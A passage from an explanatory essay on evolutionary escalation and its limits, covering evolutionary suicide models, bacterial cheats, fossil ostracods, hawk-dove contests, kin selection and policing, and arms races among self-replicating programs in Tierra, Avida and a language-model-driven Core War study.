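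Evidence from wild animals is less consistent. Jukka Jokela and colleagues studied a New Zealand freshwater snail that has both sexual and asexual forms. Clones that were common at the start became more prone to infection over several years and then declined sharply, while the number of sexual snails changed much less. Kathryn Hanley and colleagues found that an asexual gecko species carried fewer mites than the two sexual species from which it arose, the opposite of what the theory might suggest. In the wild, *C. elegans* reproduces by mating perhaps 1 per cent of the time, so parasites like those in the experiment evidently do not keep its natural populations mating often.

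In 2004, Sarah Otto and Scott Nuismer modelled many kinds of interaction between species and found that most selected against sex, because mating breaks up combinations of genes that work well. Parasites probably favour sex in some species, particularly where infections are severe and the parasites adapt quickly to common hosts, but they are unlikely to explain by themselves why sex is so widespread.

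## When escalation harms or destroys the population

Rivalry can make every member of a population worse off without making the population smaller, and a population can shrink without dying out. The damage takes three main forms:

- The population stays about the same size but yields less. Crowded tall plants set less seed than dwarfs, for example, but a forest that drops far more seeds than it has room for stays full.
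- The population shrinks, which exposes it to bad luck. If each animal has an even chance of dying before it breeds, a population of 100 is practically certain to have survivors, but a population of five will lose every member in one season out of 32.
- Selection pushes a trait past a point beyond which the population cannot persist at all. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide.

J. B. S. Haldane recognised in 1932 that competition within a species could drive it extinct. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, illustrate his reasoning with trees, which put more into wood and less into seed as they grow taller, and may also take longer to mature. Biologists worked out the mathematics only in the 1990s.

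### A runaway that shrinks the population

In 1994 Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams modelled the evolution of body size under asymmetric competition, in which the larger of two rivals suffers less from the other's presence. However, the habitat can support fewer large animals than small ones. In a simple version of their model, the effect of competition on an animal of size *x* among rivals of size *X* is multiplied by e^(−*a*(*x* − *X*)), and the habitat can support *K*₀e^(−*cx*) animals of size *x*.

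Suppose one more unit of size reduces the competition an animal feels by 10 per cent and the number of animals the habitat can support by 5 per cent. The runaway then goes as follows:

1. The habitat is full, with 10,000 animals of the same size.
2. A mutant one unit larger appears. The habitat could support only 9,500 animals like it, but the 10,000 residents affect it only as much as 9,000 rivals of its own size would. Its descendants therefore multiply.
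3. The larger type replaces the smaller one. All the animals are now the same size again, so none has an advantage, and the population settles at 9,500.
4. A mutant that is larger still appears, and the same thing happens again.

After 50 rounds about 770 animals are left, and after 100 rounds about 60. The runaway continues as long as one more unit of size removes a larger fraction of the competition than of the habitat's capacity, which here means *a* > *c*. If the drawback of size grows faster than the advantage, the race stops where the two fractions are equal.

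The population in this model never reaches zero, because each round removes only 5 per cent of what is left. Extinction requires bad luck, such as a run of poor seasons. Dieckmann and Ferrière report that populations died out in a 2002 model by Mathias and Kisdi, which followed individual animals and included chance.

The result also depends on how the model treats crowding. In Matsuda and Abrams's model, the animals always fill their habitat, so being larger than a rival helps an animal as much when 60 remain as it did when there were 10,000. Éva Kisdi points out that runaway escalation may instead stop because a smaller population competes less. In one such model, from Kisdi's course exercise *Evolutionary Arms Race and Disarmament*, each rival does a fixed amount of harm, so halving the number of rivals also halves the benefit of being slightly larger than them.

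### Extinction at a threshold

Evolutionary suicide can happen without bad luck. One necessary condition, according to *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001), is that the population collapses abruptly when the evolving trait crosses a threshold, instead of dwindling smoothly to zero.

If a population dwindled smoothly, its members would be so sparse near the threshold that beating rivals would bring almost no benefit. Selection would then favour mutants that reproduce best in a nearly empty habitat. These mutants are further from the threshold, so the population would be pulled back. In an abrupt collapse, rivals are still plentiful just before the threshold, so selection keeps favouring the trait that lets an animal beat them.

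Populations can collapse abruptly when animals do worse at low density, for example because they struggle to find mates. Ecologists call this disadvantage an Allee effect. The following invented example is based on Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model. Let *N* be the population in hundreds, and let *B* be the number of young an animal would have each year if mates were easy to find. In a population of *N*, it has *BN*/(1 + *N*) young a year. Animals die at a rate of 1 + *N* a year, where the *N* is due to competition. Each step up in size reduces *B* by 0.1, but an animal one step larger than its rivals suffers 10 per cent less from competition.

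| Steps up in size | Young per year with plentiful mates (*B*) | Stable population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05 | 268 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 207 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 125 |
| 11 | 3.95 | none |

After ten steps, the 125 animals have 2.25 young each per year and die at the same rate. A mutant one step larger has only 2.19 young, but its death rate is 2.13, so its descendants spread. This advantage lasts only while the smaller animals are common. Once the larger animals have replaced them, they compete with rivals of their own size and their death rate rises to 2.25. The population then shrinks, mates become harder to find, and births cannot balance deaths at any smaller number of animals.

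Some populations may collapse without going extinct. In a 2002 model by Fabio Dercole and colleagues, also described by Dieckmann and Ferrière, the population drops to a second, much lower stable level. Competition is weaker at this level, so selection can favour smaller animals again, unless the population dies out by chance first.

Biologists have found evolutionary suicide in models of many other situations. In a separate 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, prey evolve how much effort to put into foraging under the threat of predators. Vitale and Kisdi call this model the earliest example in *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (2018). In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (2013), Parvinen and Dieckmann describe consumers of a resource that cannot recover once it becomes too scarce. A consumer that harvests more intensively always leaves more offspring than its rivals, so harvesting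 increases until the resource and its consumers both die out.

Evolution that drives a population extinct usually does so through an abrupt collapse, but some diseases can cause a gradual decline instead. *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016) models infections such as sexually transmitted diseases, which can keep spreading when hosts are rare because hosts still seek each other out. A strain that spreads better keeps its advantage however few hosts remain, so it can gradually drive both them and itself to extinction. This can happen even if the disease evolves to be less deadly. Infected hosts then live longer and infect more others, and if infection reduces fertility, the population may have too few births to survive.

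Most of these models assume asexual reproduction, but sex does not seem to prevent evolutionary suicide. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated a sexual population in which ten genes controlled a competitive trait, and it still evolved to extinction. When its members varied widely in this trait, the population stayed at the threshold for a while, because the deaths of the most extreme animals reduced competition among the rest.

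### Bacteria that ruined their own populations

The best experimental evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, its cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, and some of them become spores that can survive starvation. In *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues discuss a 2003 study of cheating strains by Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer. When mixed with normal cells, cheats produce more than their share of the spores. But they cannot form spores without normal cells, so a population with too many cheats may leave no survivors.

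Suppose cheats begin as 1 per cent of the cells and leave twice as many spores per cell as normal cells. After seven rounds of starvation and regrowth, they make up 56 per cent. If a fruiting body needs at least half its cells to be normal, the next starvation kills the whole population, although cheats did better than normal cells in every earlier round.

When Fiegna and Velicer mixed cheats with normal cells, some mixtures died out completely. In others, the cheats persisted, or died out and left the normal cells alive. The experiment is good evidence that a type can spread and destroy its population, but not that this often happens in nature, because the cheats came from laboratory strains and the researchers mixed them in deliberately.

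Researchers mixed nine natural strains of *M. xanthus* from distant places in every possible pair. Most mixtures produced fewer spores than expected because the two strains harmed each other, and some populations died out. These strains had not evolved together, so the experiment does not show what happens among neighbours in the soil.

### Extinction in fossil ostracods

Ostracods are small crustaceans with a hinged, two-part shell. In one large group, males have longer shells than females because they need room for the organs that pump and transfer sperm, so palaeontologists can estimate from fossils how much males invested in reproduction. This investment probably reflects competition between sperm, since living males of this group do not seem to use their shells to fight or attract females.

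Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, followed 93 species through 71 rock samples from Mississippi. The samples span about 17.5 million years, ending about 66 million years ago. A species can be missing from a sample without being extinct, so the researchers used a method wildlife biologists developed for animals they mark, release and try to recapture.

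Species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years and were expected to last 1.6 million years. For species with the lowest, the rate was 0.06 and the expected duration was 15.5 million years. These figures are a fitted model's predictions for the two extremes, not averages for two groups of species. The researchers compared 576 models, and those in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3 per cent of the statistical support.

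Widespread species were less likely to die out, and extinction rates differed between families, but neither these patterns nor body size accounted for the link with male investment. A second set of rocks in Alabama gave similar results. The main weakness is that nobody knows the species' family tree, so Martins and colleagues could allow for shared ancestry only by sorting the species into three broad groups. They also had direct measurements for only 69 species and used averages from related species for the other 24.

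The cause is uncertain too. Males may have used resources they needed to survive, or harmed females while competing to fertilise their eggs. If a few males fathered most of the young, the population may also have had less of the genetic variation it needed to adapt to change. The study is evidence that costly rivalry raises the risk of extinction. It does not show that male investment rose before species died out, so it is not evidence that these species evolved towards their own extinction.

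Competition for mates could also protect a species, because males with harmful mutations may father fewer young. Martins and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which such competition helped populations adapt and others in which it did not. Studies of wild animals have found either a higher risk of extinction or no effect, but they used indirect measures such as population decline or conservation status.

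*Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) later compared ostracods from before and after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Both very high and very low male investment became less common after the extinction. The shift away from high investment came mostly from evolution within surviving genera, and only partly from the extinction of high-investment genera.

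### The Irish elk

The Irish elk, an extinct giant deer with antlers that could span more than three metres, is often cited as a species destroyed by its own weapons. Rankin and colleagues say its antlers may have contributed to its extinction, but call this far from certain. The species had lived with enormous antlers for a very long time, and the climate and vegetation were changing when it declined. Only males grew antlers, while population growth depends mainly on how many young the females raise.

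A single extinct species cannot show that large weapons are dangerous. Suppose 5 of 20 deer species with large antlers die out, and 10 of 40 with small ones. The risk is 25 per cent in both groups, but people might still blame large antlers for the five extinctions because they are striking. The ostracod study is much better evidence because it compares many species, including those that invested little and died out anyway.

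### Why suicidal populations are hard to observe

A population that has evolved to extinction is no longer there to study, so biologists mostly see species in which this has not happened. Mats Gyllenberg points out that evolutionary suicide begins at a relatively high population density. The population may therefore seem to be doing well until shortly before it collapses, and the collapse is very fast compared with the evolution that led to it. In some of Parvinen and Dieckmann's models, the population fluctuates strongly before it dies out, but populations fluctuate for many other reasons.

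If rivalry reduces a population from 10,000 to 60 and a drought then kills the last 60, observers may blame the drought. To show that rivalry was responsible, they would need to know that the competitive trait was spreading, that it was shrinking the population, and that a population without it would have survived. In the fossil record, an abrupt collapse caused by rivalry would look much like one caused by a sudden change in the environment.

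Evolutionary suicide is common in ecological models, but researchers have rarely looked for it in real populations, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*. Queller and Strassmann regard the contribution of evolutionary conflict to extinction as an open question. They suspect it may add to the background extinction rate but is not the main cause of mass extinctions.

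### What selection among populations can correct

If wasteful populations die out more often, the survivors should be less wasteful on average. Rankin and colleagues modelled this with two species that compete for partly the same resources. Selection pushes individuals in one species towards spending about 9 per cent of their energy on fighting each other, while members of the other never fight. If the fighting species lived alone, its population would be only about 9 per cent smaller than without fighting. When the two live together, the peaceful species drives the fighting species extinct before its fighting reaches that level.

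They also simulated communities of many species, in which new species resembled their ancestors. Each species had its own incentive for selfishness, a number that measures how much an individual can gain from fighting its own kind. In simulations where fighting was very wasteful, the median incentive fell from about 3.5 to 1.6 when species lived alone, because the most selfish ones died out. When species competed with each other, it fell to 0.6.

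Selection among species changes which species exist, but it does not make restraint advantageous to an individual. Within each surviving species, selection still favours whatever level of fighting gives an individual the most offspring. Mutation can also keep producing new cheats.

Cheats may also spread to new populations faster than they destroy old ones. Suppose a population with cheats lasts 50 generations and sends cheats to a healthy population once every 40 generations on average. It infects an average of 1.25 others before it dies, so cheating spreads. If it lasts only 20 generations, it infects an average of 0.5, and cheating dies out unless mutation produces new cheats. Selection among populations therefore removes cheats more easily when they destroy their populations quickly.

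Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model in which a species lives in many separate patches, and small local populations need immigrants from other patches to survive. Leaving a patch is dangerous, so selection favours individuals that stay. When too few leave, the whole species dies out, and no group that disperses more readily is left to replace it.

Competition between species can even favor wasteful species. In Rankin and colleagues' model, fighting harms only the species that fights, but taller trees could shade out a species that stayed short and saved resources for seed.

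It is unclear how much selection among species has reduced rivalry in nature. Rankin and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to fight may never be strong enough to cause many extinctions. Either way, living species would not show ruinous levels of conflict, so the absence of such conflict alone cannot show which explanation is right. Species introduced to new places offer a better test. If Rankin and colleagues are right, those with intense internal conflict should fail more often when they meet unfamiliar competitors.

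## What stops escalation short of total commitment

Extinction removes only the populations that rivalry damages most. In surviving populations, several other mechanisms can stop escalation, but each fails under some conditions.

### Upkeep that outgrows the advantage

A race for size ends when an animal would lose more offspring by growing larger than it would gain. In Matsuda and Abrams's model of runaway evolution, the race never reached that point. Kisdi (1999), in *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition*, compared the advantage of size with its effect on *r*, the rate at which animals of a given size would multiply without competitors.

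Suppose *r* falls linearly from 1 at size 0 to 0 at size 100, and each extra unit of size reduces competition by 10 per cent. At size 50, another unit removes only 2 per cent of the remaining *r*, so the animals keep getting larger. At size 90, it removes 10 per cent, and the race stops. In this model, the race always stops before *r* reaches zero, because the percentage lost with each unit rises without limit as *r* shrinks. But by size 90 the animals have lost nine tenths of their capacity to multiply. Escalation never stops if *r* never reaches zero and each step always removes a smaller percentage of *r* than of the competition.

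In Soay sheep, a primitive Scottish breed, one gene creates a trade-off between males' survival and their breeding success. According to *Balancing Selection for Deleterious Alleles in Livestock*, males with two copies of the large-horn version survive less well, and males with two copies of the small-horn version breed less successfully. Males with one of each do best overall, so neither version replaces the other.

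The burden is sometimes less clear. In *A negative association between horn length and survival*, Douhard, Crampe and colleagues (2020) studied an unhunted population of Pyrenean chamois, a goat-like animal. Both sexes could grow long horns with no apparent loss of lifespan, although males with greater horn growth survived less well in their prime. Comparisons like this can miss a real burden, because a well-fed male may grow long horns and still live long.

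### Fights that cost more than the prize

A weapon that takes few resources to carry can still be dangerous to use. The hawk–dove game shows how danger limits fighting. Two animals meet over a prize that would raise the winner's fitness by *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its fitness by *C*. A dove displays, but leaves if its opponent attacks. When two evenly matched hawks or two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

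| Average pay-off to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| a dove | 0 | *V*/2 |

If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* and a dove averages (1 − *p*)*V*/2. The hawk's lead is therefore

(*V* − *pC*)/2.

Hawks spread when *p* is below *V*/*C* and decline when it is above, so they settle at a fraction *V*/*C* of the population. If an animal gains 30 units from the prize and loses 100 from an injury, 30 per cent of the animals are hawks. Two hawks then meet in 9 per cent of contests, and injuries take away an average of 9 units per contest, or 30 per cent of the prize. A population of doves would lose nothing. As Grafen points out, such models predict restraint only in the sense that animals do not always fight as hard as they can. They still predict much more fighting than is good for the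 population.

When the value of the contested resource (*V*) exceeds the harm from losing a fight (*C*), nothing in the hawk-dove model limits escalation. A hawk then does better than a dove even if every other animal is a hawk, so doves disappear. Restraint disappears in a similar way among animals that fight to the death.

In *The hawk-dove game in a sexually reproducing species explains a colorful polymorphism*, Kokko, Griffith and Pryke (2022) argue that Gouldian finches, small Australian birds with red or black heads, are the first documented example of inherited hawk and dove types in a real animal population. *Is vigilance a personality trait?* puts the red-headed birds, which are more aggressive, at about 30 per cent of most populations. Red-headed birds are also more cautious in dangerous situations. Because the two types differ in more than how they fight, it would be risky to conclude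 from the 30 per cent figure that an injury harms a finch about three times as much as winning the prize benefits it.

The values of *V* and *C* also depend on how other animals behave. Respect for ownership raises *V*, because the winner of a territory keeps it for longer, and lowers *C*, because an animal without a territory has less to lose. Grafen's desperado effect therefore arises where territories last, are needed for breeding and are rarely vacant. Respect for ownership is more likely to persist in speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for patches of sunlight that may be gone in two hours.

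Leimar and McNamara note that Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper explained limited fighting with a "retaliator", an animal that displays peacefully but fights back if attacked, and that the idea probably came from Cold War theories of deterrence. Later work gave more weight to what a loser can still expect from the rest of its life than to the threat of retaliation.

### Rivals that assess each other

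Most rivals are not evenly matched, and an animal that can tell it is the weaker one may do better to leave. The condition for a fight to the death also applies to injuries, with the harm from injury, *C*, replacing the future offspring lost by dying. Against a rival that is sure to fight, an animal should fight only if its chance of winning exceeds *C*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* is the value of the prize. If *V* is 30 and *C* is 100, it needs a 77 per cent chance, so the weaker animal, whose chance is below 50 per cent, should leave.

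Red deer stags do much of their assessing by roaring. They may then walk side by side, and only some pairs go on to lock antlers. Roaring contests settle about half of disputes, according to *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, which draws on fieldwork from the 1970s. *The logical stag* (Clutton-Brock, Albon and Gibson, 1979) found that stags tend to avoid opponents they are unlikely to beat and fight most often, and hardest, where they have most to gain. Even so, up to 6 per cent of rutting stags suffer a permanent injury each year.

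Assessment works only if a weak animal cannot easily sound strong. Larger stags have roars with lower formants, which are the resonances of the throat and mouth. In playback experiments, stags reacted more strongly to roars with lower formants. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)* found no such effect when researchers changed only the pitch, though it tested few stags. Fighting ability also depends on more than size, since it changes during the season without any obvious change in a stag's size. *The Roaring of Red Deer and the Evolution of Honest Advertisement* (Clutton-Brock and Albon, 1979) concluded that stags assess traits linked to body condition.

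Leimar and McNamara also describe a version of the fatal fighting model for less dangerous contests. Rivals start with displays that take little effort and carry little risk, and only closely matched rivals go on to more dangerous behaviour, from which they learn more about each other. Contests between males of a small cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*, broadly follow this sequence.

Assessment can fail to prevent a fight because rivals are too similar to tell apart, or because some traits exaggerate an animal's strength. It also fails when the weaker animal has little to gain by retreating, which is called the desperado effect. If winning is worth 100 points and an injury subtracts only 30, an animal with a one-in-four chance of winning should fight. According to Grafen, the effect can apply to small adults, which will stay small and keep losing, but not to young animals, which can retreat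 from older rivals and expect to win when they are older.

Even when assessment works well, it spares animals only the harm and effort of fighting. A stag still gains by being large enough to make others leave, so selection for size and antlers can continue even when stags rarely fight.

### Competitors that leave the race

An animal that can't win contests may still breed by avoiding them. Some male sticklebacks build and defend nests, while others sneak in to fertilise the eggs. *Gouldian finches are followers with black-headed females taking the lead* describes three kinds of male in the ruff, a wading bird. Some hold territories, some wait around the edges, and some look like females and mate by stealth. Queller and Strassmann list shade tolerance as the equivalent among plants, since a plant that can live on dim light does not need to match its neighbours' height.

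Kisdi's model shows how far the race must go before such types can invade. In a settled population of large animals, competition exactly cancels their growth rate *r*. If a large rival harms a small animal twice as much as it harms another large one, a small newcomer faces competition equal to twice the large animals' *r*, and it multiplies only if its own *r* is higher than that. Small animals can therefore invade once the large ones have given up more than half of their growth rate. If large rivals were 20 times as harmful to small animals as to each other, they could give up 95 per cent before small ones could invade. Alternatives to competing therefore do little to limit escalation when winners can exclude everyone else, and they do nothing to limit it among honeybee queens, because a losing queen has no alternative.

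Males that withdraw from fighting may also end up competing in another way. In *Loss of Paired Weapons Leads to Larger Testes and a Lighter Load*, cactus bugs that grew no weapon legs had heavier testes, which are useful in sperm competition. They also had less weight to carry in flight, which could help them reach females elsewhere. But sperm competition can be intense too, as it is among male antechinuses.

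### Disarmament

Small competitors can sometimes reverse a race towards larger size. In one of Kisdi's examples, animals evolve to a size of 17.2 on an arbitrary scale where negative numbers mean very small animals. Selection then favours both slightly larger and slightly smaller mutants, and the population splits into two types. The larger type eventually dies out. By then the smaller type is below 11.4, the size under which an animal gains more by shrinking than it loses in contests, so it shrinks to −6.9. With the growth formula Kisdi chose, the final population is more than 300 times as dense as it was just before the split.

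Evolution can favor smaller bodies even though larger animals still win fights. In *Evolutionary Arms Race and Disarmament*, Kisdi explains that once two animals differ greatly in size, the larger one wins almost every fight, and a further difference hardly changes the outcome. A small animal therefore loses little by becoming smaller. A large one may also shrink and keep winning, so both types can evolve to be smaller together.

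A halt in escalation may be temporary. Kisdi, Jacobs and Geritz (2001), in *Red Queen Evolution by Cycles of Evolutionary Branching and Extinction*, simulated a population that splits into two types, both of which shrink until one dies out. The survivor then grows again until it splits, and the cycle repeats. They acknowledge that they did not derive their competition formula from the behaviour of real animals. The many-species model in *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* also produced repeated falls in body size when competitors interfered strongly with each other.

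It is unclear how often populations split by size in nature. Kisdi re-examined four older models of contests and found that a population could split in only two. In sexual species, interbreeding also keeps producing animals of intermediate size, so a split requires animals to mate mainly with others like themselves.

Animals lose their defences more easily when their predators are absent. On an island without predators, animals that put fewer resources into defence have more left for breeding, and over the generations they may stop recognising predators at all. The loss can be partial where only some kinds of predator are missing. Hawaii's native birds, for example, evolved with a hawk and an owl but without snakes or small ground mammals (*Responses to terrestrial nest predators by endemic and introduced Hawaiian birds*).

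Guam shows what can happen when a predator reaches birds that live without defences against it. Ten or fewer brown tree snakes, possibly just one pregnant female, reached the island in the 1940s, probably as stowaways. By the mid-1980s, every native insect-eating bird had gone from most of the island, according to *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds*. Two species survived in tiny populations, a starling on an air base and a swiftlet in three caves. The snake very likely caused the losses, because nearby Saipan, Tinian and Rota still have fairly healthy bird populations and the surviving starlings live where people trap the snakes. Nobody measured how much the birds had gained by living without defences, so Guam is better evidence of the danger of losing defences than of the benefits.

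### Rivals that share genes

An animal that harms a relative also harms copies of its own genes. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the relative's gain and *C* the helper's loss. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much likelier two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is usually a half for full siblings and an eighth for cousins. (In this rule *r* is not a growth rate, and *C* is not the cost of an injury.)

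The same rule limits rivalry, because selection favours taking something from a neighbour only if the gain exceeds *r* times the neighbour's loss. This is why selection stopped favouring tall growth in the first section's plant game once neighbours were closely enough related.

Animals that stay near their birthplace live mostly among relatives, which favours restraint. But if a spared neighbour raises extra young, those young compete with other relatives for places to live, much as brothers in a fig compete for the same mates. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* explains that in the simplest model the two effects cancel exactly, so staying close to home makes altruism neither more nor less likely to evolve.

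The cancellation does not always hold. In the same paper, altruism can gain an advantage when animals adjust their dispersal to crowding, presumably because some of the extra young then compete with strangers instead of relatives.

### Rivalry held down by others

Honeybee workers lay far fewer eggs than their kinship alone would lead them to. A worker cannot mate, but her unfertilised eggs develop into males. Her relatedness is a half to her own sons and only a quarter to the queen's, so selection should favour workers that lay. Yet at most one worker in a thousand does, according to *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load in Hemolymph*, because other workers remove 99 per cent of worker-laid eggs.

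Biologists call this worker policing. In some species, workers also attack nestmates whose ovaries are active. One explanation is relatedness. A worker's relatedness to a full sister's son is three eighths, and to a half-sister's son one eighth. If the queen has mated equally with *n* males, the average over all the other workers' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

When a queen mates with more than two males, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is below a quarter, which is her relatedness to the queen's sons. The worker then gains by removing other workers' eggs in favour of the queen's. Honeybee queens mate with many more than two males.

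The other explanation for policing is efficiency, since a colony may raise fewer young if its workers spend their time laying eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists had neglected this possibility. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), which summarises the research, concludes that relatedness is not the whole reason for policing. Under either explanation, the workers that police must benefit from doing so. If the queen dies and the colony cannot raise another, workers activate their ovaries and begin to lay.

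A similar kind of suppression operates inside single organisms. An animal carries two copies of most chromosomes, and each copy normally gets into half of its eggs or sperm. Some genes get into more than half. A gene that gets into 90 per cent of a carrier's sperm can spread when rare even if carriers leave up to 44 per cent fewer offspring, because 0.9 × 0.56 is just over a half. Genes on other chromosomes also lose out when carriers leave fewer offspring, but they don't benefit from the bias, so selection favours any that suppress it. Queller and Strassmann report that such suppressors often evolve, and that the bias can return when the animals breed with a species that lacks them.

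Mechanisms like these helped units that were once separate become single organisms, in what biologists call major evolutionary transitions. Genes came together in cells, cells in bodies and, in some insects, individuals in colonies. At each step, rivalry within the new unit had to fall far enough for its parts to work together, but rivalry between the new units could continue. A stag's cells cooperate to build the antlers it uses to fight other stags. A honeybee colony that polices its workers still raises queens that kill each other.

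None of these limits on escalation requires foresight or agreement. Even policing evolves because individuals that police others leave more copies of their genes. Upkeep, danger, assessment, alternative ways of living and disarmament require only that an individual does better by holding back, so they can leave a population close to total commitment, like the animals that stopped growing at size 90. Kinship and policing can stop a race much earlier, but kinship does so only if the rivals share genes whose copies do not compete for the same places, and policing only if others gain by enforcing restraint.

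## Arms races among self-replicating programs

Since the early 1990s, researchers have let computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for a computer's time and memory. Researchers can count the instructions each program executes, whereas biologists can rarely measure what share of an animal's resources goes into rivalry. The results of these experiments depend heavily on the rules the researchers set, including how much computing time each program gets.

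### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, released one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into a virtual computer called Tierra. Its descendants, which Ray calls creatures, use processor time much as organisms use energy, and their habitat is a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Tierra's operating system introduces random copying errors and, once the memory is about 80 per cent full, removes creatures, mainly the oldest and those that make the most mistakes. A type spreads only by leaving more copies of itself, because no one scores the creatures or chooses which should breed.

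Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. A single mutation can make a creature identify its middle as its end, so that it copies only its first 45 instructions. The shortened copy lacks the routine for copying, but it can run a neighbour's. It multiplies faster than its host because it has less to copy. When parasites become too common, most have no host within reach and die out, and the hosts recover.

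Several further adaptations followed:

1. Some hosts, 79 instructions long, resisted the 45-instruction parasites.
2. A parasite of 51 instructions got past that resistance.
3. "Hyper-parasites" captured the processor time of any parasite that used their copying routine, and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites extinct.
4. The hyper-parasites then had mostly close relatives as neighbours. Creatures of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only beside others like them.
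5. Cheats of 27 instructions settled between these cooperators and captured their processor time.

Ray (1995), in *an intricate adaptation*, calls this an arms race that lasted a billion executed instructions. The programs evolved adaptations and counter-adaptations, but there is little sign of escalation, since most of the new types were smaller than the original program.

The creatures also evolved to copy themselves in less processor time. The first took 839 processor cycles, while the smallest that evolved, at 22 instructions, took 146, according to *Evolutionary Optimization* (Ray, 1995). *Complex Structures* (Ray, 1995) reports that such improvements reached a plateau, and that running the system longer brought no significant further evolution.

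The advantage of being small depended on how Tierra divided processor time. If every creature gets the same amount, a small one finishes copying itself sooner. Ray could also give larger creatures more time.

| Processor time for each creature | What happened to creature size |
|---|---|
| the same for all | fell to as little as 23 instructions, from 82 in one version of Tierra |
| in proportion to size | stayed near 80 for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 |
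| rising faster than size | usually grew to the upper hundreds, and in one run passed 23,000 |

The last rule made Tierra more like a forest, because a larger creature took a larger share of a fixed supply of processor time.

One creature had an adaptation that doubled its share of processor time but raised the number of cycles it needed to copy each instruction from five to six. About a sixth of the work in its copying loop therefore went into competing for processor time. If every creature had the adaptation, presumably none would get a larger share and all would copy themselves more slowly, a shared loss like that of the tall plants in the first section.

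Two of the communities with size-neutral rules died out soon after their main types grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had kept the error rate constant, so longer programs picked up more errors. If one instruction in 1,000 is miscopied, for example, 92 per cent of 80-instruction copies are perfect, compared with only 25 per cent of 1,400-instruction copies. These deaths resemble evolutionary suicide, although it is not clear that rivalry caused the growth.

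### Parasites and complexity in Avida

Avida is a later system in which self-copying programs earn processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues added parasites, each of which could infect a host only if it performed at least one of the same operations. An infected host lost 80 per cent of its processor time to the parasite. The researchers chose that figure, so it is not evidence of how much harm parasites evolve to do.

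Hosts could use any of nine operations and gained no more from a hard one than from an easy one. Even the shortest program that can perform the hardest operation needs nearly 20 precisely coordinated instructions, yet that operation evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

Zaman and colleagues argue that an escalating arms race cannot by itself explain this apparent escalation. Performing a hard operation gives a host no general protection in Avida, because any parasite that performs the same operation can infect it. Hosts and parasites could have cycled between easy operations indefinitely, as in fluctuating Red Queen dynamics.

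Individual parasites often came to perform four or five operations, including some that hosts had abandoned. Zaman and colleagues call this the parasites' "memory". A host could therefore no longer escape by going back to an old operation, and the new ones still available tended to be harder.

Further experiments support this explanation. Hosts evolved less complex operations when they faced an unchanging mix of parasites taken from the midpoint of an earlier run. The same happened when the researchers replayed the parasites' evolution from an earlier run, so the parasites no longer responded to the hosts. When the researchers kept only one resistant host and one successful parasite at each step, which removed most of the memory, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

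The hosts probably invested more in defence, since they performed harder operations for no extra reward. But the study measured how complex those operations were, not what share of processor time they used. Complexity also did not rise without limit. Populations that started with the hardest operation became simpler and settled at about the same level as those that started with the easiest.

### Replicators that arise from random code

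Ray wrote the first creature himself, but replicators can also arise in a "soup" of random programs that run together and overwrite one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues found in *BFF* (2026) that random mutation alone can produce the first replicator, but that replicators take over the soup only if programs interact.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), the researchers' system let programs that solved mathematical problems interact more often, but it never copied any programs. Replicators and problem-solvers evolved together, because a program that could not copy itself was overwritten no matter how well it solved problems.

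Contests between self-replicating programs do not always become more destructive. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), random programs drew on one limited energy budget to run, interact and copy themselves. Replicators evolved stable strategies that did not destroy their neighbours, even when they had to solve tasks together to get energy. The shared budget may have helped, since energy that a program uses to attack is no longer available for copying.

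### Digital Red Queen

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 instructions, and each is designed to make the others crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors and then repeatedly modify them.

Each round produces one champion, which must do well in a battle against the champions of earlier rounds. The score rewards both surviving and eliminating opponents. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through a battle, for example, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. An outside program keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, has the language model alter these, and then picks the champion. Some warriors copy their own code during a battle, but they do not produce the next round's warriors. The old champions never change, so only the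 new warriors adapt.

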